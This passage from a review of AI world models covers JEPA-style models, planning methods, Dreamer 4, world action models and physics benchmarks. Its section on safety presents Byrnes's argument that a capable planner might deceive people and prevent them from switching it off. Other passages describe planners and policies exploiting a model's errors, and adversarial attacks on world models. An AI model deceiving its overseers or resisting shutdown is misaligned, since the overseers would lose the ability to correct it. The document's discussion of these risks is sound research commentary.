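LeWorldModel averages only one point higher than DINO-WM, but it scores 22 points higher on Push-T and 12 points lower on the cube task, the most realistic of the four. Maes and colleagues suggest that a small encoder has more trouble learning from complicated 3D images, whereas DINOv2 was already trained on millions of varied photographs. In this test, DINO-WM also ran without the robot's own position readings, which its original design used. LeWorldModel still scored higher on Push-T when DINO-WM had them.

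LeWorldModel is much faster than DINO-WM, however. It represents a frame with about 200 times fewer tokens, and Maes and colleagues report that it plans up to 48 times as fast, in under a second. When they gave both models the same amount of computation, LeWorldModel also outperformed DINO-WM on the cube task. Gao and Xu measured 33.7 seconds for LeWorldModel's planning, so the two teams probably timed different amounts of work. The ratios within each paper are therefore more informative than the times.

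LeWorldModel uses an ordinary rollout, predicting the result of one action at a time, so early errors can grow. In Fast LeWorldModel, Gao and Xu train the predictor to go directly from the current frame to the result of the first one, two, three or more actions. It makes all these predictions at once, which cuts total planning time from 33.7 to 16.1 seconds, and its errors grow more slowly.

More than half of the improvement in the average comes from Two-Room, the simplest task, where success rose from 87% to 98%. Maes and colleagues had suggested that LeWorldModel did badly there because the SIGReg penalty pushes very simple data to spread over too many dimensions. Fast LeWorldModel also uses SIGReg, so the penalty cannot be the whole explanation. Errors that built up during rollouts probably contributed.

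LeWorldModel's representations contain a good deal of physical information. On Push-T, a linear read-out of the block's position had a correlation of 0.99 with the true position, and a read-out of its angle had a correlation of 0.90. The model's prediction error rose sharply when the researchers made an object jump to a new place, but not significantly when they changed its colour. All these results come from simulators, and Maes and colleagues acknowledge that planning works only over short periods and that the model needs recorded actions and varied training data.

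UniJEPA, from August 2026, uses one encoder and one predictor for both changes in a video over time and changes to an image's brightness or colours. Lanji and colleagues report 78.1% on Something-Something v2, slightly above V-JEPA 2, and a planning success rate of 75.8%, compared with 74.6% for DINO-WM and 68.9% for LeWorldModel. These planning rates can't be compared directly with those in the table above, because Lanji and colleagues used a different set of tasks, with mazes, pushing and groups of particles.

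Several problems with the paper are reasons to wait for independent confirmation. It does not specify which data the large video model trained on, and two of its figure references are broken. Its proof that the model cannot collapse is also unconvincing. The penalty measures a squared deviation from a standard bell curve. If that means the distance from the centre of the curve, the penalty is lowest when every representation is zero, which is complete collapse.

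### How the models cope with unfamiliar scenes

Pascale Fung, a co-founder of AMI Labs, compared JEPA with generative world models in a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026. Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* summarises her view that JEPA models are smaller, faster and much more robust to noise and changes in the environment. LeWorldModel supports the claims about size and speed, but the evidence on robustness is less favourable.

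Tech Times reported that two preprints from LeCun's circle in late May 2026 had proved the value of the JEPA target and shown that current models were brittle. The proof is in the preprint by Klindt and colleagues, which does not test brittleness. The evidence of brittleness is in *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which describes a platform for testing world models under controlled changes. On Push-T, even mild visual changes sharply reduced planning success for most of the models tested, which included LeWorldModel, PLDM and DINO-WM. Prediction error rose in less familiar settings, but the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so a robot could not simply check its error to tell whether to trust a plan.

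*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) found a large difference between encoders. Changing the appearance of objects in Push-T sharply reduced LeWorldModel's success rate but only moderately reduced DINO-WM's. Changing the background colour hurt every model, but LeWorldModel most. Every model failed when an object's shape changed, because shape also affects how the object moves when pushed. Training on varied images can teach an encoder to treat red and blue blocks as the same kind of thing, but it doesn't teach a predictor how a block with an unfamiliar shape will slide.

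Models that generate video have similar problems. *ST-WAM* (2026) describes robot models that predicted a future resembling their training data instead of the scene in front of them when the background, lighting or camera angle changed. In *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026), a robot model that used only representations from a reconstruction-trained encoder succeeded 94.3% of the time under changed lighting but 51.2% from a changed viewpoint. Adding representations from a general-purpose vision encoder improved results under every type of change. ST-WAM, which predicts both kinds of representation, succeeded in 61.5% of real-world trials under visual changes, compared with 25.8% for an earlier video-based model.

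Both approaches are also vulnerable to deliberate interference. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) altered the input images of LeWorldModel, DINO-WM, Cosmos 3 and r2Dreamer, and caused all four to misrepresent the current scene. Making Cosmos 3's predictions wrong was easy, but steering them towards a particular false outcome was harder.

These results suggest that an encoder's training data matters a lot for robustness, perhaps more than whether the model predicts pixels or representations. The comparison with DINO-WM still gives JEPA's supporters some encouragement, because DINOv2 also learned by matching representations rather than reconstructing images. LeWorldModel might become much more robust if trained on similarly broad data, but its developers have not yet tested this.

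### Comparing the two targets directly

A fair comparison would change only the prediction target and keep the data, network and amount of training the same, but few studies do this. Wang and colleagues cite Yeom and colleagues as evidence that prediction, rather than reconstruction, makes representations useful for recovering actions. But Yeom and colleagues say that their comparison of different encoders cannot isolate the effect of the training target.

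Their results justify the caution. The R² scores below are for the same four simulated tasks.

| Encoder | What it learned to predict | Original encoder | After training to infer actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Representations of hidden parts of a video | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| VideoMAE | Pixels of hidden parts of a video | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Web-DINO | Representations of images | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Cosmos-1 image encoder | Pixels of the same image | −0.36 | −0.29 |

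VideoMAE, which predicts pixels, scored slightly higher than V-JEPA 2 before the extra training. In a more closely matched version of the extra training, V-JEPA 2 led by only 0.86 to 0.83. The gap between the two video encoders and the two image encoders is much larger, so learning from video seems to matter more for recovering actions than whether the model predicts pixels or representations. The scores are also weak evidence of how well a robot will perform. When Yeom and colleagues used two of these encoders to supply targets for a robot policy, they found no clear overall improvement in unfamiliar conditions.

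Scardecchia and Yang ran a better-controlled experiment. They trained copies of one pretrained image encoder and decoder on robot videos, each with a different objective, and then trained the same kind of video generator on each copy's representations. The standard objective was to reconstruct each frame. The generated video improved when they added a second objective, which made the next representation easy to predict from the current one and the robot's action. Adding an objective to predict the next frame's pixels barely helped.

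The decoder also received an earlier frame to copy from, so the representation no longer had to store every unchanging detail of the room. With both changes, errors over long periods and in unfamiliar scenes fell by 15 to 24%, and the system needed up to five times fewer denoising steps to reach the same quality.

This is good evidence that a predictable representation is valuable, but it doesn't show that developers should abandon pixels, because the successful systems still learned to reconstruct frames. In the artificial world with the moving dot, training only for predictability captured the dot well but lost nearly everything else. Training for both predictability and reconstruction preserved the observation almost as well as reconstruction alone, and reduced the error in predicting the next representation by a factor of almost 50. LeCun is probably right that predicting pixels alone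 is a poor way to learn how things move. His stronger claim, that world models should not generate observations at all, has much less support.

### Slow features and unreadable predictions

A JEPA can still learn the wrong things with the usual safeguards against collapse. Suppose every training video shows a dot moving through a maze, and each maze has a different layout. An encoder could record only the layout. Because the layout never changes within a video, every prediction would be perfect. Because it differs between videos, the representations would vary enough to satisfy a variance penalty. The model would still be useless for moving the dot.

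LeCun and colleagues described this preference for slow-changing features in 2022. Terver and colleagues found a severe case on Two Rooms with randomly placed walls. Their full model reached the goal in 97% of attempts, but success fell to 1% when they removed a term that required the network to infer the action from two successive representations. That term forces the encoder to represent whatever the action moves, but it needs recorded actions, which ordinary internet video lacks. V-JEPA 2's score on Something-Something v2 shows that a model can learn about motion from video without action labels, though it may not represent every small, fast-moving object that a robot might need to control.

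JEPA predictions are also hard for people to read, which Wang and colleagues list as the approach's main drawback. The output is a list of numbers that other software must be trained to interpret. By contrast, a person can watch a generated video and see that a cup fell in the wrong direction. A vision-language model can also judge from the video whether a robot completed its task, which lets developers test robot policies without running them on real machines.

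After training a JEPA, developers can train a decoder to turn its representations into pictures. Maes and colleagues did this for LeWorldModel, and the pictures showed the overall scene correctly but did not fully preserve the angle of the robot's gripper. Scardecchia and Yang cite other models whose pictures lose background textures, or the arrangement of objects in front of an unchanging background. The representation may still contain a detail that is missing from the picture, because the decoder may have failed to extract it. To find out, developers have to train a separate read-out for each quantity they care about, such as the gripper's angle, and they can only do that for quantities they think to check.

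## Using the model to choose actions

A world model predicts what an action will do, but a system also needs a way to choose the action. Developers use world models for this in four ways. A system can use the model to search for a plan each time it acts. It can learn a policy beforehand by trying out actions in the model. A single network can generate an action together with a prediction of what will follow. Finally, developers can use the model as a simulator to train or test policies built by other means.

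The choice of method depends mainly on how often the task changes and how quickly the machine has to react. Planning suits a robot that gets a new request every few minutes, while a robot that puts cups on saucers all day is better served by practising that task once, in advance. World action models, which generate actions and futures together, appeal to developers who have plenty of video but little data from their own robot. A simulator helps most when real trials are slow or dangerous.

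### Searching for a plan

The usual search procedure is the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw candidate action sequences at random from a bell curve.
2. Roll each one out in the world model and compute its cost, typically the distance between the representation of the predicted outcome and that of a picture of the goal.
3. Keep the few candidates with the lowest cost.
4. Centre the bell curve on their average, narrow it to match their spread, and draw again.

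Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup 6 centimetres with one push, and the model predicts that the cup will move 0.8 times as far as the gripper. The planner starts with a bell curve of push lengths centred on 5 centimetres. Each round, it tries six pushes in the model and keeps the best three.

| Round | Pushes tried (cm) | Predicted movement of the cup (cm) | Best three pushes | New centre | New spread |
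|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0.8, 2.4, 3.2, 4.8, 6.4, 8.0 | 6, 8, 10 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6, 7, 7.6, 8.2, 9, 10 | 4.8, 5.6, 6.1, 6.6, 7.2, 8.0 | 7, 7.6, 8.2 | 7.6 | 0.5 |

After two rounds, the planner chooses a push of 7.6 centimetres, close to the ideal 7.5. When a plan has several actions, each candidate is a sequence of actions, and the search needs to try many more of them. The planners that Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined in *Search or Scoring?* try 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 rollouts per plan.

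Most systems limit the growth of errors by replanning after every action or two. Engineers call this model predictive control, and *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes it as the core of LeCun's 2022 design. In *DINO-WM* (2024), replanning raised the success rate from 74% to 96% on a task that involves getting past a wall, and from 80% to 98% in a maze.

Because the world model is a neural network, a planner can also calculate how a small change to each action would affect the cost, then adjust the actions to lower it. This gradient method works well when every step towards the goal lowers the cost. It gets stuck when the robot first has to move away from the goal, for instance to go around a wall. On the block-pushing task Push-T, the gradient planner in *DINO-WM* succeeded 28% of the time and the cross-entropy planner 86%.

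### V-JEPA 2-AC on real robot arms

The best-known test of such planning on real robots used V-JEPA 2-AC, the action-conditioned version of Meta's V-JEPA 2. For *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the researchers froze the video encoder and trained a predictor of about 300 million parameters on just under 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a dataset that people made by steering Franka robot arms. Each action is seven numbers giving the changes in the gripper's position, orientation and opening. The recordings included some failed attempts, which a world model needs in its training data, but no labels identified them.

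The researchers then ran the model on Franka arms in two labs not included in Droid. Each arm had one uncalibrated camera and received pictures of the goal. For comparison, they tested Octo, a policy pretrained on more than a million robot recordings and then trained further on all of Droid. The rates below are averages over the two labs, with ten attempts per task in each.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
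|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Oddly, V-JEPA 2-AC did better at picking up and placing an object than at grasping alone. Chance may explain part of this, but the researchers also gave it more help with picking and placing. They provided three pictures, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and the model worked towards them for 4, 10 and 4 steps respectively. People had therefore already divided the task into stages, and the planner only had to find the movements.

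The planning times in the previous section come from a single study, which measured 16 seconds per action for V-JEPA 2-AC and 4 minutes for a video generator, Nvidia's first Cosmos model. At those speeds, planning a task of 20 actions would take 5 minutes 20 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC and 80 minutes with Cosmos, not counting arm movement. Cosmos also tested only a tenth as many candidates, so V-JEPA 2-AC was about 150 times faster per candidate. With Cosmos, the arm reached the target position in 80% of attempts but never picked up and placed an object.

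That gap will have narrowed, because newer video generators need far fewer denoising steps. Both planners also looked only one action ahead in this comparison, so it is weak evidence about long plans. V-JEPA 2-AC also has to infer from the image which way a command will move the arm, which is hard when the robot's base is out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked for all their experiments.

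### Good predictions and bad plans

*What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (Terver, Yang and colleagues, 2025) varied design choices one at a time to find out which ones matter. The cross-entropy method was the best search procedure overall. Adding the robot's own position readings to the camera images consistently helped. Without them, the arm in one simulator got close to its goal and then swung back and forth, because moving the last few millimetres hardly changed the representation. Larger models planned better on real robot data but not in simple simulators.

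Encoders from the DINO family, which learned from still images, beat V-JEPA's video encoders. The researchers suggest that DINO separates objects more sharply, so a predictor can more easily learn how each one moves. The result is credible partly because it is unfavorable to V-JEPA, which several of the researchers, including LeCun, had worked on.

When Terver and colleagues combined the best choices, their model succeeded at 70% of Push-T tasks and 79% of wall tasks. The version for real robot arms did much worse in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen it had not trained on. It succeeded at 25% of reaching tasks and 31% of placing tasks, compared with 16% and 33% for a retrained V-JEPA 2-AC. The researchers also warn that a model can accurately predict the results of a long series of actions and still plan badly.

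Long rollouts make planning harder because errors feed on themselves. If each prediction adds an error of δ and multiplies the existing error by up to Λ, the total after H steps can reach

δ(Λ^H − 1)/(Λ − 1)

With δ at 1 millimetre and Λ at 1.2, the error could in the worst case reach 7 millimetres after 5 steps and 19 centimetres after 20. Developers can reduce Λ by training the predictor on its own rollouts, but this makes single predictions slightly less accurate. Terver and colleagues found that two-step rollouts worked best in simulators and six-step rollouts worked best on real robot data.

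Jia and colleagues asked why individual plans fail. In a search failure, a good plan would have scored higher than the one chosen, but the planner never tried it. In a scoring failure, the planner chooses a bad plan because the model predicts a better outcome than the plan delivers. To tell the two apart, they used tasks with a known solution and had the planner score that solution as well as its own candidates.

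On Push-T, the planner usually failed because its search did not find a good enough action sequence. In 17 of 20 failures, its scoring ranked the known solution above all 900 candidates that the researchers had recorded. The remedy is to give the planner better candidates. On 96 further tasks, adding action sequences from similar demonstrations raised the number of successes from 62 to 78 for one model and from 68 to 82 for another.

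On Metaworld, a simulator in which a robot arm does jobs such as opening doors, the problem was the model's predictions. When the researchers scored real outcomes, a success scored better than a failure 94% of the time. This fell to 54%, barely better than chance, when the planner scored predicted outcomes, as it must when choosing an action. In one case, the model predicted that an action would open a door, but the door stayed half open.

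A planner exploits such errors without anyone intending it to. Suppose all its candidates are equally good in reality, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The candidate that looks best is then the one the model overrates most. With N candidates, it looks better than it is by roughly

σ√(2 ln N)

That is 3.4σ for 300 candidates and 4.3σ for 9,000. A larger search therefore finds plans that only look better. In the experiments, quadrupling the search improved real outcomes only where search failures were the main problem.

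On Metaworld, using the model to choose among action sequences from similar demonstrations solved at most 87 of 168 tasks, while averaging the 30 closest sequences and executing the result, without the model, solved 127. A model may also be reliable for short plans but unreliable for longer ones. Doubling the distance to the goal on Push-T turned half of one model's failures into scoring failures. These were all short simulated tasks, so the results could differ on real robots.

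Even a correct prediction can get the wrong score if distance in the representation is a poor measure of success. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) tested latent world models with each of the main safeguards against collapse. In an environment called Cup, every version mixed tipped cups with upright ones in its representations, so a plan that knocked the cup over could appear to end close to the goal. Planning failed in 38 to 52% of trials with goals forty steps away. The safeguards prevent collapse, but they don't ensure that the representations of tipped and upright cups are far apart.

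### Planning at several time scales

Long plans would be hard to find even if predictions were more accurate, because the number of possible plans multiplies with each step. If a robot has five options at each step, there are 625 plans of four steps and about 95 trillion plans of twenty. People avoid this problem by planning in stages. Someone making tea decides to fill the kettle before working out how to move an arm, and never plans the whole task as a list of muscle commands.

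LeCun's 2022 paper proposed that machines should plan at several levels, with an upper level that predicts the results of large steps and sets goals for the levels below. *Embodied AI Agents* describes actions ranging from motor commands that change every few milliseconds to steps such as "insert the battery" that take seconds or minutes. The difficulty is learning what the large steps should be.

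In *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations to train a policy to carry out complete skills, such as moving one block onto another, each with 256 motor commands. They then trained a version of LeWorldModel to predict the scene after a whole skill, so a plan of six skills needs 6 predictions instead of 1,536. With hand-written labels for the skills, the system succeeded in over 90% of simulated block tasks that needed up to six skills, but did worse on longer ones.

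The labels came with rules about when each skill is possible. For example, the robot can't move a block that has another on top. Much of the advantage came from these rules, because they kept the planner from considering impossible actions. When the system had to learn its own codes for which object moves where, it did as well as with the labels on single skills, but its success rate was only half to three-quarters as high on tasks requiring two to five skills. People still had to divide the demonstrations into skills. On tasks requiring more than six skills, the search was the limiting factor, so a better predictor alone would not have helped.

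Other methods try to learn the levels themselves. Matoses Gimenez and colleagues describe HWM, which compresses sequences of small actions into latent actions for an upper level. The upper level's predictions then serve as subgoals for the lower one. *CriticJEPA* (2026) cites *H-JEPA*, a 2026 paper by LeCun, AMI Labs' Michael Rabbat and others on learning hierarchical world models end to end. The systems with the clearest results on long tasks still rely on people to define the stages.

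### Practising inside the model

A planner repeats its search every time it acts. The alternative is to train a policy on the model's rollouts so that it can choose actions without a search, as Ha and Schmidhuber did with *Doom*. The best-known modern version is the Dreamer series, which Danijar Hafner leads. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the third Dreamer learned to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* without human examples, but it needed up to 100 million steps in the real game, and a robot that learned this way would break many objects.

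Dreamer 4 never played the game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used only the 2,541 hours of recorded play, with key presses and mouse movements, that OpenAI had collected for VPT. Training had three phases:

1. The world model learned to predict the next frames from past frames and actions.
2. The developers added a policy, which learned to imitate the players, and a reward model, which learned to recognise when a player had completed one of 20 tasks, such as making a tool.
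3. The policy practised in rollouts. The reward model scored the results, and another part of the network estimated the reward that would follow after the rollout ended.

A policy that practises in a model can exploit the model's errors, just as a planner can. To limit this, Hafner and colleagues penalised the policy for moving too far from what human players do. They also trained the policy, but not the model, on extra clips of successful play, because a model that had seen mostly successes might predict success too readily.

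In 1,000 one-hour games with random worlds, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time and an iron one 29% of the time. It found a diamond in 0.7% of games, or about seven. A policy built from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 and trained on the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to get a diamond, so seven successes without practising in the real game are an impressive first, but the success rate is far too low for practical use. The agent also followed a fixed list of tasks that led towards diamonds, so people had again supplied the stages.

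In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all the video but included the actions for only some of the footage. With 100 hours of actions, the model achieved 85% of the improvement from the full set of actions on one measure of picture accuracy, and all of it on another. It could also predict the effects of actions in two parts of the game where it was trained on video without actions. The agent that found diamonds used the actions for all 2,541 hours, so nobody has yet shown that 100 hours are enough for that task.

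The researchers also tested Dreamer 4 by letting a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the larger version of Oasis. When the player placed a few blocks in Oasis, it often filled in a large structure that the player hadn't built. Oasis had apparently learned what usually appears after a few blocks are placed rather than the effect of placing each one. However, Dreamer 4's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed.

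### World action models

A world action model avoids the search in another way. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, distinguish four designs:

- A video model generates the desired future, and an inverse dynamics model works out which actions would produce it. Developers can train the two on different data, but any mistake in the video carries over into the actions.
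- The video model stops before it has produced finished frames, and an action network reads its internal representations. This is faster, but people can no longer inspect the predicted future.
- One network generates the video and the actions jointly, as Nvidia's Cosmos 3 can.
- The network learns to predict the future only as an additional exercise during training, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues with two-armed robots.

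In most of these designs, the robot generates one possible future and acts on it. It doesn't compare what would happen if it pushed the cup once, twice or three times, so it cannot weigh the risk of a fall as a planner does. Developers can add some comparison between futures. The robot maker 1X, which uses the first design for its humanoid NEO, says in *From Video to Action* that it generates several possible futures and rejects those the robot's body could not carry out.

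The approach is fast because it produces only one future. DreamZero, the model in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), has 14 billion parameters and generates video, yet it makes seven decisions a second when controlling a robot. V-JEPA 2-AC took over a hundred times as long for each decision because it compared thousands of candidate actions. The two models ran on different hardware, but the difference in speed still weakens the argument that predicting pixels is too slow for control.

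Training on 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or other robots, with no action data, improved DreamZero's performance on unfamiliar tasks by over 42% in relative terms. DreamZero also adapted to a new robot using 30 minutes of data from that robot handling objects with no particular task. These results support the idea that much of what a video model learns applies to more than one body.

Companies report further successes, mostly from their own tests. Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs How World Action Models Reshape Robot Manipulation* compares two versions of Cosmos 3 with the same final training on Droid. The version that had already trained on actions from several fields succeeded in 36.8% of tasks on the RoboLab test, compared with 28.1% for the other. Because the versions differed in their earlier training, the result is better evidence for varied action data than for the architecture, though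 Nvidia calls it clear evidence for the architecture. Nvidia's technical report also says that Cosmos 3 was the best policy on RoboArena, which compares robot policies, when the report was written.

Runway released Praxis-1 on 30 September 2026, and anyone can download its parameters and use them commercially. The model receives camera images, the robot's state and a task, and outputs actions. According to Runway, training on large amounts of video gives the model a head start on a new robot, though developers still have to train it further for each one. Germanidis says the robot maker Standard Bots is working with Runway to use the model on its arms. Odyssey's robot-arm results with Odyssey-3, described in the first section, are also company claims. It would take independent trials on the same robots and tasks to tell how much either company's video training helps.

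Nvidia's *What Is a World Action Model?* acknowledges that models trained on ordinary video judge depth imperfectly, so a robot may reach too far or not far enough even when its predicted video looks right. Competing designs are also hard to compare because developers usually change the video model, training data and method of control all at once. *OpenWAM*, a Stanford project, addresses this with a shared video model, trained on over 10,000 hours of robot video, to which researchers can attach four arrangements for generating video and actions.

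### Generated worlds as simulators

Robot developers can also keep their existing policy and use a world model in place of a real kitchen or road. Mei and colleagues list several uses, including generating training examples, supplying predictions and rewards for reinforcement learning, and testing policies before running them on a real robot. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses Genie 3 to simulate driving. This is useful because developers can ask for situations that would be rare or dangerous on a real street.

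A generated world can be useful for comparing policies even if its success rates are wrong. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 60% and 40% of the time on a real robot, and 50%, 35% and 20% of the time in the generated world. A developer would still pick the best one. But someone deciding whether a robot is safe enough to sell needs the real rate. Runway's *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation* makes this distinction and tests whether a generated world ranks policies correctly. It covers one type of arm at a table, and Runway says it is still working on predicting absolute rates.

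The main objection is that a generated world has no ground truth. A conventional simulator can report that a car hit someone, but with a video model, another network has to infer this from the images. Researchers have done little to address this problem. Of the 200 works that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 62.5% mainly contribute to making generated worlds controllable, while 22.5% contribute to reporting their state and 17% to their physics.

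It is also hard to tell whether a failure in simulation comes from the policy or the world model. If a simulated car skids off the road, its policy may have braked too late, or the model may have made the road too slippery. Developers can check by running the same policies in reality and comparing the results. Such checks are easiest for ordinary driving, where there is plenty of real data. Generated worlds are most attractive for rare events, but there are few real cases of these to compare.

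A policy trained in a generated world may learn to exploit that world's errors, as can happen with planning and Dreamer. This is less of a risk when the generated world is used only to test the policy, because the policy has had no chance to adapt to the errors. Long tests are still a problem because errors grow during a rollout. 1X has built a world model for this kind of testing. It predicts what a humanoid robot's cameras will see and estimates whether the robot will succeed at its task.

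### Whether objectives make such systems safe

LeCun argues that planning with a world model will make advanced AI controllable. In his 2022 paper, a cost module scores each predicted future. Part of it, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired, so training cannot change it. Another part, the critic, learns to estimate future intrinsic cost. LeCun has since called this approach objective-driven AI. Some costs describe the task, and others, which he calls guardrails, penalise harm. The system can only choose actions by minimising the total cost, so in his view it has to respect the guardrails. He contrasts this with LLMs, which developers train to behave well without being able to guarantee that they will.

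As a simple guardrail, the cup planner in the first section rejected any plan with at least a one in ten chance of a fall. Its owner could change that limit to one in a hundred without retraining the model. This is an advantage over a policy, whose risk tolerance is spread across millions of parameters.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, replied in a 2023 essay, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He accepts that such a system's behaviour would depend on its intrinsic cost, but points out that LeCun offers only brief suggestions about what that cost should contain. A limit on falling cups is easy to write, but nobody knows how to write a function that scores a predicted future by how well it respects human welfare.

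Byrnes also argues that the drives LeCun does suggest, such as curiosity, could make a capable system dangerous. A planner that minimises almost any cost over a long period may do better if it deceives people and prevents them from switching it off. According to Byrnes, nobody has yet proposed an intrinsic cost that gives strong reason to expect an AI to be both controllable and competent enough for work such as scientific research.

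LeCun has publicly answered such critics by saying that people will work out good objectives gradually. He says societies already use laws to steer people and companies, and engineers made jet engines reliable through years of refinement without first having a complete theory of safety. These comparisons are reasonable for a planner that takes 16 seconds to move a robot arm, because its owner can see a bad result and correct the objective. They don't address Byrnes's main concern, which is about systems capable enough to hide bad results or resist correction. LeCun expects to build such systems in stages and notice problems early, and much of the disagreement is about whether that will be possible.

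Even a perfectly written guardrail can fail, because the planner applies its costs to predicted futures, which may be wrong. In the experiments on failed plans, a scoring rule that worked well on real outcomes in Metaworld was nearly useless on predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that a third push leaves the cup standing, the plan passes the guardrail and the cup falls. Searching among thousands of plans makes such mistakes more likely, because the planner tends to choose plans whose risks the model underestimates. Developers can add limits that do not depend on predictions, such as a motor that stops when it measures too much force. Such limits work for a robot arm but are much harder to devise for harms that no sensor measures.

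## Testing whether a model has learned how the world works

Planning goes wrong when a model predicts badly, so developers want to test its predictions before a robot depends on them. The easiest tests check only whether the model reacts to an impossible event. Others compare its predictions with filmed experiments, or test it under conditions absent from its training data. A model could do well on all of these tests and still not help a robot, so researchers also measure whether machines act better when they use it.

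### Surprise at impossible events

Infants can't say what they know about physics, so psychologists show them two similar scenes, one of them physically impossible, and measure how long they look at each. If infants look longer when a toy behind a screen turns out to have vanished, they probably expected it to be there. Psychologists call this method violation of expectation.

For a video model, prediction error takes the place of looking time. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. The model received some frames of a video and predicted the representation of the frames that followed. The researchers defined surprise as the distance between this prediction and the representation of the actual frames, and counted the model as right if surprise was higher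 for the impossible video than for the possible one.

The comparison needs matched videos because events that obey physics can also be hard to predict, such as the way a glass shatters. The usual design has four videos. In two, a ball rolls towards a brick and either bounces off or passes through it. In the other two there is no brick, and the ball either rolls on or swerves for no reason. A model that always predicts the ball will keep going straight gets the pair without the brick right and the pair with the brick wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. To get both pairs right, a model has to take the brick into account.

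V-JEPA identified the impossible video 98% of the time on *IntPhys* (2018), a set of simple computer-generated videos. It scored 66% on another collection, GRASP, and 62% on a third, InfLevel-lab. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two vision-language models did only slightly better than untrained networks. Untrained networks are a useful comparison because visual cues in some videos reveal the answer. These networks averaged 58% on GRASP's videos about whether an object has support.

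Garrido and colleagues found that a version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video still beat chance on IntPhys. This fits the results from children's head cameras, where a similar amount of video was enough to learn depth, motion and simple contact. However, V-JEPA succeeded mostly on tests of whether objects continue to exist and keep their shape. It did not do significantly better than untrained networks on GRASP's tests of solidity and collisions, both of which a robot depends on when it pushes cups.

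V-JEPA also matched or beat people on IntPhys, but people made many errors on the test. In one condition, they misjudged 30% of the videos when the impossible event was visible and 51% when it was hidden.

Meta's researchers then made a harder test because V-JEPA had nearly reached the maximum score on the earlier one. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,416 videos of realistic scenes. Many have a moving camera, and in every video something hides the object for a while. Random guessing would again score 50%.

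| Tested | What it outputs | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Representations | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Representations | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | Compressed frames | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | A rating of each video | Not given | 96.4% | 92.4% |

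The main-set scores overstate the models' performance because they come from the best of about a dozen settings. The researchers ran the held-out set only once. V-JEPA 2's score there is equivalent to getting 97 of 172 pairs right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

The table also weakens the first study's conclusion that V-JEPA succeeded because it predicts in a learned representation. Garrido and colleagues drew that conclusion because pixel prediction did so badly. But Cosmos-4B, an early Nvidia model, scored 85.4% on the same videos, although its encoder learned to preserve pictures. The models also trained on different data, so the prediction target may not explain the difference in their scores.

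A low score on a surprise test can reflect a model's short memory rather than a lack of physical knowledge. The predictors process 16 to 32 frames at a time, and the IntPhys 2 videos last about ten seconds. If 16 frames have to cover a whole video, the model receives fewer than two frames a second and may miss a collision. If the frames are closer together, the model may no longer have the frame in which a ball rolled out of sight.

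The scores are also from 2025, and developers have since replaced the vision-language models in the table with much stronger ones. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) also uses IntPhys 2 and suggests that more video may not be enough. Surprise tests are harder to apply to generators that start from a text description, since these have no opening frames to continue. *LikePhys* (2025) proposes comparing the likelihoods such a model assigns to possible and impossible videos.

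### Continuing a filmed experiment

A model can detect that a cup has vanished without being able to predict how far a cup will slide. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, which tests predictions against real experiments, such as a falling domino that is about to hit the next one. The researchers ran each of 66 experiments twice and filmed every run from three angles, which gave 396 eight-second videos.

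A video generator receives a text description and the start of a filmed experiment, then generates the last five seconds. Some generators receive the first three seconds, while others receive only the final frame of those three seconds. Scores from the two formats aren't comparable because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

Software marks the pixels that change in the real and generated videos and calculates how much the marked areas overlap. Suppose 1,000 pixels change in each video and 600 of those pixels change in both. The overlap is 600 divided by the 1,400 pixels that change in either video, or 0.43. Two real takes of an experiment don't match perfectly either. If 1,000 pixels change in each take and 900 change in both, their overlap is 900/1,100, or 0.82. The generated video's score is 0.43/0.82, or 52% of the score for a real repeat.

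The current version, Physics-IQ Verified, combines four such ratios for each video:

score = ¼ [min(1, S/S₀) + min(1, T/T₀) + min(1, W/W₀) + min(1, M₀/M)]

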